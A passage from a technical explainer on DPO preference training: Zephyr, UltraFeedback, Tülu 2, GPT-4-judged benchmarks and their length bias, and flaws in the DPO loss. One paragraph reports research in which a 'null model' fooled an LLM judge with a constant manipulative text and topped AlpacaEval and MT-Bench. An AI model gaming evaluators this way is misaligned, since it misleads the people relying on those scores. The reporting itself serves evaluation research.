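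Teams also had to find the right learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, wrote in Interconnects that the usual default is $3\times10^{-4}$. Zephyr's DPO stage peaked at $5\times10^{-7}$, 600 times lower, which was low "to the extent of confusion" for many practitioners. The original DPO paper had used $10^{-6}$ in May 2023, but not every team adopted a rate that low. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, from December 2023, cites a comparison by Nvidia that used $9\times10^{-6}$ for DPO and found PPO slightly ahead. Lambert considered that rate too high for the result to be strong evidence.

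Mistral AI, a French startup, had just released the base model, Mistral 7B. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model scored 6.84 on MT-Bench after simple fine-tuning on public instruction data. Meta's best chat model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, scored 6.86 with ten times as many parameters. Developers who started from Mistral 7B could therefore nearly match Meta's model on this benchmark before doing any preference training.

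### GPT-4 in place of human labelers

Human comparisons were scarce, so Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 do the labeling. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, and it included large and small members of the same model families so that a family's writing style would not by itself indicate the quality of an answer.

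GPT-4 was then given all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons for its scores. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has 255,864 scored answers, which can be combined into about 340,000 pairs.

To see whether people would agree with GPT-4, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on these scores alone and tested it on four datasets of human judgments. It picked the answer people had preferred 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open reward model with results on all four. The new model's accuracy is decent, given how often human labelers disagree.

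Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback for PPO and best-of-$N$ sampling, while Tunstall and colleagues paired it with DPO to train Zephyr. The data were off-policy for Zephyr because other models had written every answer.

### The Zephyr recipe

The procedure has three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Start from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. A first model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues. Train Mistral 7B on these for one epoch (one pass through the data) with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.
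2. **Preference pairs.** For each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, take the answer with the highest score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Always rejecting the worst answer would have given easier and less varied pairs.
3. **DPO.** Use the model from the first step as both the starting policy and the frozen reference model. Set $\beta$ to 0.1 and train for three epochs in batches of 32 pairs. The learning rate climbs to $5\times10^{-7}$ over the first tenth of the steps and then falls linearly.

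The team's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or at most 64 GPU-hours each. That excludes the pretraining of Mistral 7B and the GPT-4 labels, which others had already paid for and made free to download. A university group could afford the remaining training.

Argilla, a company that makes tools for inspecting training data, browsed the pairs after the release and found that some answers with the top overall score of 10 had highly negative written critiques. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Tunstall and colleagues describe choosing answers by their mean score, but Argilla's *Notus 7B v1* indicates that the released pairs followed the overall score from the critique. Choosing by the average of the four separate ratings changes the chosen answer for around 30,000 of 63,000 prompts, according to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*.

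Argilla then reran the DPO stage on its own version of the pairs, using a single machine with eight A100s. It reported that the resulting model, Notus, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, so better labels probably helped. But Zephyr had done well even though nearly half of the chosen answers in its training pairs would have been different under another reasonable reading of GPT-4's scores.

### What each stage contributed

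Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. On AlpacaEval it won 90.60% of comparisons, between GPT-3.5-turbo (89.37%) and Llama 2-Chat 70B (92.66%). Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, scored 6.19 on MT-Bench and won 87.83% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

Zephyr became famous for beating Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, but most of its lead probably came from its base model, Mistral 7B. The Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), breaks down the MT-Bench scores by category. Zephyr led by 5.10 to 3.15 in coding and by 4.45 to 3.30 in math, while the two models were nearly level in writing, humanities and science. Coding and math account for almost four-fifths of the overall lead. In a blog post about the same project, also titled *Camels in a changing climate*, Ivison (2023) points out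 that Llama 2 was weak at code because of its pretraining data. Zephyr was still far behind the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 7.05 in both coding and math.

Tunstall and colleagues trained the same base model with some steps left out or changed, and this ablation is a better measure of DPO's contribution.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
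| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO (Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. One epoch of DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues call this a large increase on both benchmarks, which is hard to defend for AlpacaEval, where each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The clear gain on AlpacaEval came with the second and third epochs.

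Further SFT on only the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores. The model had evidently learned something from the contrast between good and rejected answers, not just from the good ones. Rafailov and colleagues had seen much the same on Reddit summaries.

DPO without SFT failed badly because the model had never learned the format of a conversation or where to stop. When asked a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, it gave the right answer and then repeatedly printed the markers that separate the turns of a chat. DPO compares whole answers, and it seems to be a poor way to teach a format that the starting model doesn't already use.

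### Overfitting that did no visible harm

Zephyr was trained for three epochs, which is a lot for preference training, and it overfitted heavily. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*, the model's official description, includes the training log. The loss on the training pairs hovered around 0.5 during the first epoch, dropped to about 0.1 as soon as the second epoch began repeating them, and ended at 0.005. The loss on held-out pairs was lowest early in the first epoch, at 0.50, and then rose to 0.75.

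Every DPO run starts at a loss of 0.693, so by this measure the finished model was worse than an untrained one. Yet it still ranked 78% of the held-out pairs correctly, about the same share as in the first epoch. Its rankings had not become worse. It had become much more certain of all of them, including the wrong ones, and a confident mistake is expensive under a logarithmic loss. (The log also shows the chosen answers losing probability along with the rejected ones.)

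Benchmark scores did not fall. Tunstall and colleagues got their best MT-Bench result from one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO, but extra DPO training lowered the scores when they had trained the SFT model for more than one epoch. These results are weak evidence for exact numbers of epochs because, as Interconnects notes, MT-Bench differences of this size may be noise.

### Tülu 2: the same settings at 70 billion parameters

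Zephyr was a single small model, so it did not show whether the recipe would work for larger models or other base models. Ivison and colleagues started with Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 326,154 examples, some written by people and some by GPT models. Then they ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's values for $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs.

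They expected to have to adjust these values for the largest model, but the first 70B run worked, which Lambert wrote had never happened before in his career. The run no longer took a small amount of compute, needing about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, but it still avoided the separate reward model and the sampling during training that PPO requires. Ivison and colleagues believed the result was the largest DPO-trained model released so far.

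| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (math) | BBH (reasoning) | Codex-Eval (coding) | TydiQA (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 6.30 | 73.9 | 50.4 | 34.0 | 48.5 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| 7B, SFT + DPO | 6.27 | 85.1 | 50.7 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| 13B, SFT | 6.70 | 78.9 | 55.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| 13B, SFT + DPO | 7.00 | 89.5 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 48.9 | 39.7 |
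| 70B, SFT | 7.49 | 86.6 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 53.6 |
| 70B, SFT + DPO | 7.89 | 95.1 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 35.8 |

AlpacaEval win rates rose by 8.5 to 11.2 points at every size. At 70B, most of the rise came in the first two epochs, and the third added very little. The MT-Bench results are less impressive, with gains of 0.3 points at 13B, 0.4 at 70B and none at 7B, even though the 7B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11 points. The two benchmarks clearly reward different things. Length may explain part of the difference, because the DPO models wrote longer answers.

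At all three model sizes, MT-Bench scores rose for writing and roleplay but fell for coding and math. Each category has only ten questions, so a single change means little, but the same pattern at all three sizes is harder to dismiss.

GPT-4 was the judge in both benchmarks and had also labeled the training pairs, so the more reassuring evidence comes from people. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, users send a prompt of their own to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which work much like the scores in the Bradley–Terry model. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reproduces the ratings of December 22, 2023:

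- GPT-4-Turbo: 1243
- GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023 version): 1117
- Tülu 2+DPO 70B: 1110
- Llama 2-Chat 70B: 1077

A lead of 33 points means winning about 55% of votes, so users somewhat preferred Tülu 2 to Llama 2-Chat. This comparison is fairer than the one with Zephyr because both models have the same 70B base. Users rated an academic group's model, trained with public data and DPO, at least as highly as Meta's, trained with PPO and 1.4 million human comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo was still far ahead and would win about 68% of votes against Tülu 2.

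### Which ingredient mattered most?

Tülu 2 shows that DPO can improve Llama 2 models as well as Mistral 7B. The base model may still affect the size of the gain. Between SFT and the final model, Zephyr's MT-Bench score rose by 0.7 points, while the 7B Tülu 2 model's score did not change, though the two also differed in their SFT data.

The evidence that the preference data mattered is stronger. In preliminary results that Lambert presented in May 2024, DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons slightly improved Tülu 2 13B's chat, safety and truthfulness, and DPO on UltraFeedback improved them more.

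The evidence that the learning rate mattered is mainly the testimony of people who had tried other values. Lambert nevertheless attributed the breakthrough to data and hyperparameters, and thought it was partly chance that the successful models had used DPO and not PPO. This view fits what happened with Starling, another 7B chat model from that autumn. Its developers tried DPO on a model called OpenChat 3.5 and saw no significant improvement. They suspected that OpenChat 3.5 had nothing left to gain from fixed data, because its makers had already used a different form of preference training. They chose a reinforcement learning method instead, and Starling reached 8.09 on MT-Bench.

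### The price in other abilities

DPO barely changed knowledge, math and coding scores in the Tülu 2 tests, and Ivison and colleagues concluded that it does not greatly alter a model's capabilities. Reasoning scores fell by two to three points in the 7B and 70B models.

The exception is TydiQA, in which a model answers questions in several languages about a given passage. The score fell from 53.6 to 35.8 at 70B and from 53.2 to 39.7 at 13B. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that were mostly English in both stages, and suggest adding other languages. The scoring may also have contributed, because TydiQA uses F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A model that has learned to write fuller replies can therefore lose points for a correct one.

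The drop on TydiQA accounts for the whole decline in the 70B model's average over seven benchmarks, from 73.8 to 72.1. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about one point, but only because of AlpacaEval. The other five scores fell by about half a point on average. Whether DPO improved the 70B model therefore depends on how much one cares about languages other than English and how far one trusts GPT-4 as AlpacaEval's judge.

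Zephyr scored 57.44 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The score is not good evidence for or against the model, because Zephyr trained on UltraFeedback, and Cui and colleagues had put all of TruthfulQA's questions into that dataset. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback, and the Allen Institute later released a version of the dataset without those questions.

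### What a user would have noticed

Tunstall and colleagues published answers from Zephyr before and after DPO, and said they had picked some of them to make a point. In one example, a startup spends \$8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model put the total at \$16,000, while the DPO model worked through the two years and correctly arrived at \$12,000. Asked about a third year at half the previous year's amount, the SFT model said \$8,000 and the DPO model correctly said \$2,000. The DPO model then gave a three-year total of \$12,000, but the three amounts it had just listed add up to \$14,000.

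When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the SFT model warned against consuming "an adult-sized helicopter". The DPO model began with "Zero" and explained that helicopters are made of metal and plastic. In both examples, the DPO model answered more directly and gave its reasons. Multiple-choice tests don't measure this kind of change, even though users notice it.

The DPO model could also follow a request less closely than the SFT model. When a user asked for a roast, the SFT model mocked the user's burnt chicken and taste in music, while the DPO model offered "constructive criticism" about communication skills and time management. Training on GPT-4's preferences seems to have made Zephyr more polite, even when the user asked for the opposite.

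Zephyr's politeness did not make it safe. Both versions wrote a scam text message on request, and the DPO version only added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. Hugging Face had trained the model only for helpfulness and had removed the alignment built into the datasets because it found that this raised the MT-Bench score. It warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text when prompted to.

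Ivison and colleagues tested the models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to elicit hateful statements about particular groups. A classifier labeled 64.0% of Zephyr's outputs toxic, compared with 7.0% of Tülu 2 7B's after SFT, 0.5% after DPO, and none of Llama 2-Chat's. Zephyr and Tülu 2 used the same preference data and nearly identical DPO settings, so DPO itself can't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the SFT stage, where Zephyr's team had filtered out replies that sounded like refusals.

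UltraFeedback offered little protection against harmful answers, because none of its four ratings measures harmlessness. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that merging the ratings to pick a single chosen answer forces a choice of values whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding adversarial examples to the DPO stage would probably make the model safer, but left this for later work.

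### Adoption

In November 2023, Lambert had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and given up. Within weeks, Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which it trained with SFT and then DPO. *Mixtral of Experts* reports an MT-Bench score of 8.30, the best of any open-weights model that December. The model's Arena rating of 1121 put it just above every version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The release shows that a leading developer found DPO worth using, but the scores don't show how much DPO added, because they reflect the whole model, including a much stronger base.

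Larger companies adopted DPO in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, along with Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's successor to Tülu 2.

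## What the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval gains measured

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rates of Zephyr and the Tülu 2 models, and in most cases their MT-Bench scores too. GPT-4 is the judge in both benchmarks, so the gains probably reflect both better answers and features that GPT-4 rates highly regardless of quality. The Tülu 2 models wrote longer answers after DPO, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. The preferences in the training data also came from GPT-4. Votes from human users suggest that some of the improvement was real.

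### Agreement between GPT-4 and people

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on MT-Bench answers and another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. AlpacaEval's developers ran a similar check on about 650 pairs of answers, each judged by four crowd workers. Their GPT-4 judge matched the majority choice 69.2% of the time. A single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time and cost more than 20 times as much.

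GPT-4 is therefore a reasonable and cheap substitute for crowd workers, but agreement alone doesn't show why it chooses one answer over another. The AlpacaEval developers also tried a rule that ignores content and always picks the longer answer. It matched the workers' majority choice 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less often than a human did.

### Longer answers win more often

When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time and the crowd workers chose it 64%. Both also favored answers with lists. The preference for length may be justified, because better models often write more. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that in MT-Bench's data, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude usually wrote the longer answer and won, while Llama and Alpaca usually wrote the shorter one and lost, whether the judge was GPT-4 or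 a person.

To test whether model judges favor longer answers even when the extra text adds no information, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 chose it in two.

Repetition alone rarely raises GPT-4's rating of an answer, but extra detail does. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes much of the advantage of long answers to the additional information in them. A prompt designed to elicit more informative answers raised GPT-4's own win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70% without any additional training.

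DPO made answers longer. Ivison and colleagues list the average length of each model's AlpacaEval answers but give no unit. The unit must be characters, because Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 and AlpacaEval limits answers to 2,000 tokens.

| Tülu 2 model | Average length before DPO | Average length after DPO | Increase | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 | 1,437 | 15% | 2.0 |
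| 13B | 1,034 | 1,414 | 37% | 2.3 |
| 70B | 1,011 | 1,414 | 40% | 3.0 |

The last column uses odds (wins per loss) because a model that already wins 87% of its comparisons has little room to gain percentage points. On this scale, the model whose answers grew the most also gained the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The 7B model doubled its odds with answers only 15% longer, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

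After DPO, Tülu 2 70B won 95.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, more than the 91.2% won by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,090 characters. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored much higher, 9.18 to 7.89. Few people would have called Tülu 2 the better assistant, so its AlpacaEval score must partly reflect something other than quality.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

In March 2024, AlpacaEval began to correct for length by default. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, pose a counterfactual question: what would a model's win rate be if its answers were as long as the baseline's? To estimate this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$ with answer $z_m$ and a baseline $b$ with answer $z_b$, the predicted probability that $m$ wins on prompt $x$ is

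$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\text{standard deviation}}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much a longer answer helps this model. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off for large differences, so going from twice to three times the baseline's length has less effect than going from equal length to twice. The prompt term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others, which makes the other estimates more precise.

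The program computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all 805 prompts. Suppose the model and prompt terms for some prompt add up to −0.6, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then $0.8\times\tanh(1)\approx 0.61$, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.01)$, or about 50%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or about 35%.

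Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a DPO model, the range shrank from 13.7–24.6% to 23.0–23.7%.

Correcting for length also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters and were each the best of 16 samples, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. This erased its 19-point lead over GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training generally lost the most places, which fits the suspicion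 that they had benefited from the judge's length bias.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That leaves little room for further improvement, but the gain is uncertain (p = 0.07).

The length-controlled score can still be manipulated. A developer could cut a model's losing answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to their shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the latter to 12.2%. Ordinary changes in length also affect the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that different length instructions moved the length-controlled score of one DPO model, based on Llama 3 8B, from 23% to 29%.

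The regression also has to estimate the outcome of comparisons that never took place. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* instead proposes comparing each answer with a real reference answer of similar length.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

Length bias affects DPO training as well as its evaluation. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets from the original DPO experiments. The answers that human labelers chose were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogues and 8% longer in the Reddit summaries, yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers were longer at lower values of $\beta$, which let the policy move further from the reference model.

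Park and colleagues traced the problem to the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the DPO policy wrote. Standard DPO never trains on the policy's own answers, so the data cannot correct this error. The problem resembles the over-optimization of reward models in RLHF.

Their remedy is to subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeat the derivation of DPO. If $u$ is the usual margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, the new loss is

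$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

Despite its plus sign, the added term penalizes length because it makes the policy learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 0.5, as if length had already explained part of the labeler's choice. At the start of training, when $u$ is zero, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

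The length penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rates, even though the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor long answers. To compare answers of equal length, Park and colleagues matched penalized runs with ordinary DPO runs whose answers stayed short because of a high $\beta$. The penalized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

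The experiment also suggests why the original DPO run on Anthropic's dialogues peaked so early. In the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers and reached its highest win rate. After that, the answers kept getting longer and the policy drifted further from the reference model, but the win rate didn't improve. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues think a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write more, which raises its win rate with the judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

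They suspected that many open chat models had the same problem, since nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard used DPO at the time. But they didn't test any of those models, and their own was small. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) later proposed another correction to the loss in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, teaches a model to distinguish preferences about content from requests for a certain length.

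### GPT-4 as both labeler and judge

GPT-4 both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, and even a perfect correction for length would not fix this problem. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this could be a form of test contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues called the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it.

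Direct evidence on such favoritism is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 favored its own by 25%. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited for a conclusion. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. Claude and Mistral Large ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. This eases the concern that judges favor their own answers, but it is weaker evidence about open models trained on a judge's preferences, because all five models were commercial.

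Human votes from Chatbot Arena are a more relevant comparison. The table lists the December 2023 Arena ratings alongside scores on the two benchmarks. Llama 2-Chat's MT-Bench score comes from Tunstall and colleagues, and the other benchmark scores and the lengths come from Ivison and colleagues.

| Model | Average length | AlpacaEval (win %) | MT-Bench | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,041 | 97.1 | 9.26 | 1243 |
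| GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023) | 1,416 | 91.8 | 8.39 | 1117 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 1,414 | 95.1 | 7.89 | 1110 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | – | 94.5 | 6.86 | 1077 |

MT-Bench ranks the four models in the same order as Arena's human voters. AlpacaEval puts GPT-3.5-turbo last and Tülu 2 only two points behind GPT-4 Turbo, although Arena users clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Length can't explain why Tülu 2 beat GPT-3.5-turbo on AlpacaEval, because their answers were equally long. One plausible reason is that Tülu 2 was trained on GPT-4's preferences. Another is that AlpacaEval's prompts are fairly simple, which its developers warn probably makes open models look closer to the best commercial ones than they are. Four models aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

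Arena voters preferred Tülu 2 to Llama 2-Chat, which matches the results on both benchmarks, but their votes don't show how much DPO contributed because the list has no rating for Tülu 2 before DPO. Arena votes are also an imperfect standard because, as Dubois and colleagues point out, internet users may notice the surface of an answer more than its factual accuracy.

A benchmark's high correlation with the Arena can also make people too confident in small score differences. A benchmark can rank most of a long list of models correctly just by separating the strong from the weak. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that automatic rankings become much less reliable when the models are similar in strength, as they were in many of the comparisons that made DPO famous.

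### Test questions in the training data

Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, which included TruthfulQA's questions, so its TruthfulQA score is not an independent check on the gains that GPT-4 judged. Without this overlap, TruthfulQA could have provided such a check, since a model that had only learned to write longer, more polished answers should gain little on it.

Zephyr scored second highest of the 11 open models that Tunstall and colleagues compared. Even at face value, the score is weak evidence for DPO, because Mistral AI's chat version of the same base model scored only about one point lower. The contamination doesn't directly affect MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, but it leaves fewer independent tests of whether the answers GPT-4 preferred were also more accurate.

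### The two benchmarks since 2024

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, a different group from the creators of MT-Bench, showed that a model can score highly without responding to the prompt. Its "null model" returns the same text every time. With a text designed to confuse the judge about which answers it was comparing, the null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. On MT-Bench it scored 9.55. Texts that simply praised themselves won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so self-praise alone was not enough. There is no sign that Zephyr or Tülu 2 did anything like this deliberate attack, but it showed that a leaderboard score means little unless someone has also read the answers.

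By 2026, AlpacaEval was no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. An undated guide from FutureAGI, a vendor of evaluation tools, describes their scores as too close together to tell the models apart. It recommends Arena-Hard-Auto v2 and private comparisons on a company's own prompts. A vendor has an interest in recommending private tests, but scores were already close in 2023, when the original AlpacaEval had Tülu 2 within two points of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts and also uses a model as judge. The null model scored 83.0 on an earlier version of it, about the same as the best real model.

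MT-Bench is also used to test the judges themselves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses it to compare ways of reducing bias, the best of which improved Claude's results as a judge by 11.5 percentage points. The same study found that not all newer judges share GPT-4's preference for longer answers. Gemini and Llama models preferred expanded versions of answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge usually made the correct choice and picked the longer one.

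*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still lists other biases in judges, namely a preference for their own model family and for a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. It considers judges' 80% agreement with people good enough for initial screening, but not proof that a judge is reliable on every kind of task.

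## Faults found in the DPO loss, and attempts to repair it

Researchers traced several problems to DPO itself, including the growing length of answers. They described another in October 2023, the month Zephyr was released, and were still reporting new ones in 2026. Most of their papers also proposed a modified loss, so DPO soon had many variants.

### When one answer always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where labelers always prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference implies a reward gap of 1, a 99% preference a gap of 4.6, and a 100% preference an infinite gap. With an infinite gap, the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability no matter how large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

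If one response in a pair is always preferred, the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(u)$ keeps falling as the margin $u$ grows and never reaches a minimum. No value of $\beta$ sets a margin at which training should stop.

People are rarely unanimous, but a preference dataset often has only one judgment per pair, which looks the same as unanimity. Three judgments would not help much, because if 80% of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all choose it about half the time. Training on such data can produce very large margins between the chosen and rejected answers. Zephyr's final training loss of 0.005 corresponds to a margin of about 5.3, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a difference of 53 between the two log-ratios. Most of the drop in loss came after the first epoch, so early stopping is one remedy.

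RLHF also relies on the Bradley–Terry model and is in principle just as vulnerable. Azar and colleagues think RLHF does better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, so even a response that every rater preferred gets a finite score. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their repair starts from a more general objective. For some increasing function $\Psi$, the policy maximizes the average of $\Psi(q)$ minus the KL penalty, where $q$ is the probability that its answer beats a rival answer. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.6% is worth as much as going from 50% to 73%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, which can never exceed 1. Write $h$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that DPO's margin is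 $\beta h$. The IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The target comes from the optimal policy, for which $h$ equals the difference between the two answers' average win rates, divided by $\tau$. Azar and colleagues showed that a single recorded label can stand in for this difference, with a target of $1/\tau$ if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Every pair enters the loss in both orders, and the two targets average to $1/(2\tau)$.

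With $\tau=0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. In the worked example from the derivation of DPO, $h$ had already reached 10, so IPO would pull the two log-ratios closer together while DPO would keep pushing them apart. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one is always preferred, DPO eventually gives that answer a probability of 100%. IPO gives it 51% at $\tau=10$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and 99% at $\tau=0.1$.

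Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in small simulations. One had three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the overall winner at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\tau$ was large. They did not train a language model. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires data covering every answer the reference model can give, which no real dataset provides.

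IPO's fixed target has a drawback too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the loss can reach zero while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. In the worked example, the reference model's log-probability is 2 higher for the rejected answer. With $\tau=0.5$, IPO's target is 1, so a policy with zero loss would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one.

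### Chosen answers that become less likely

The worked example stopped at a loss of 0.313, with log-probabilities of −38 for the chosen answer and −46 for the rejected one. Suppose training continues until they fall to −45 and −58.

| Answer | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
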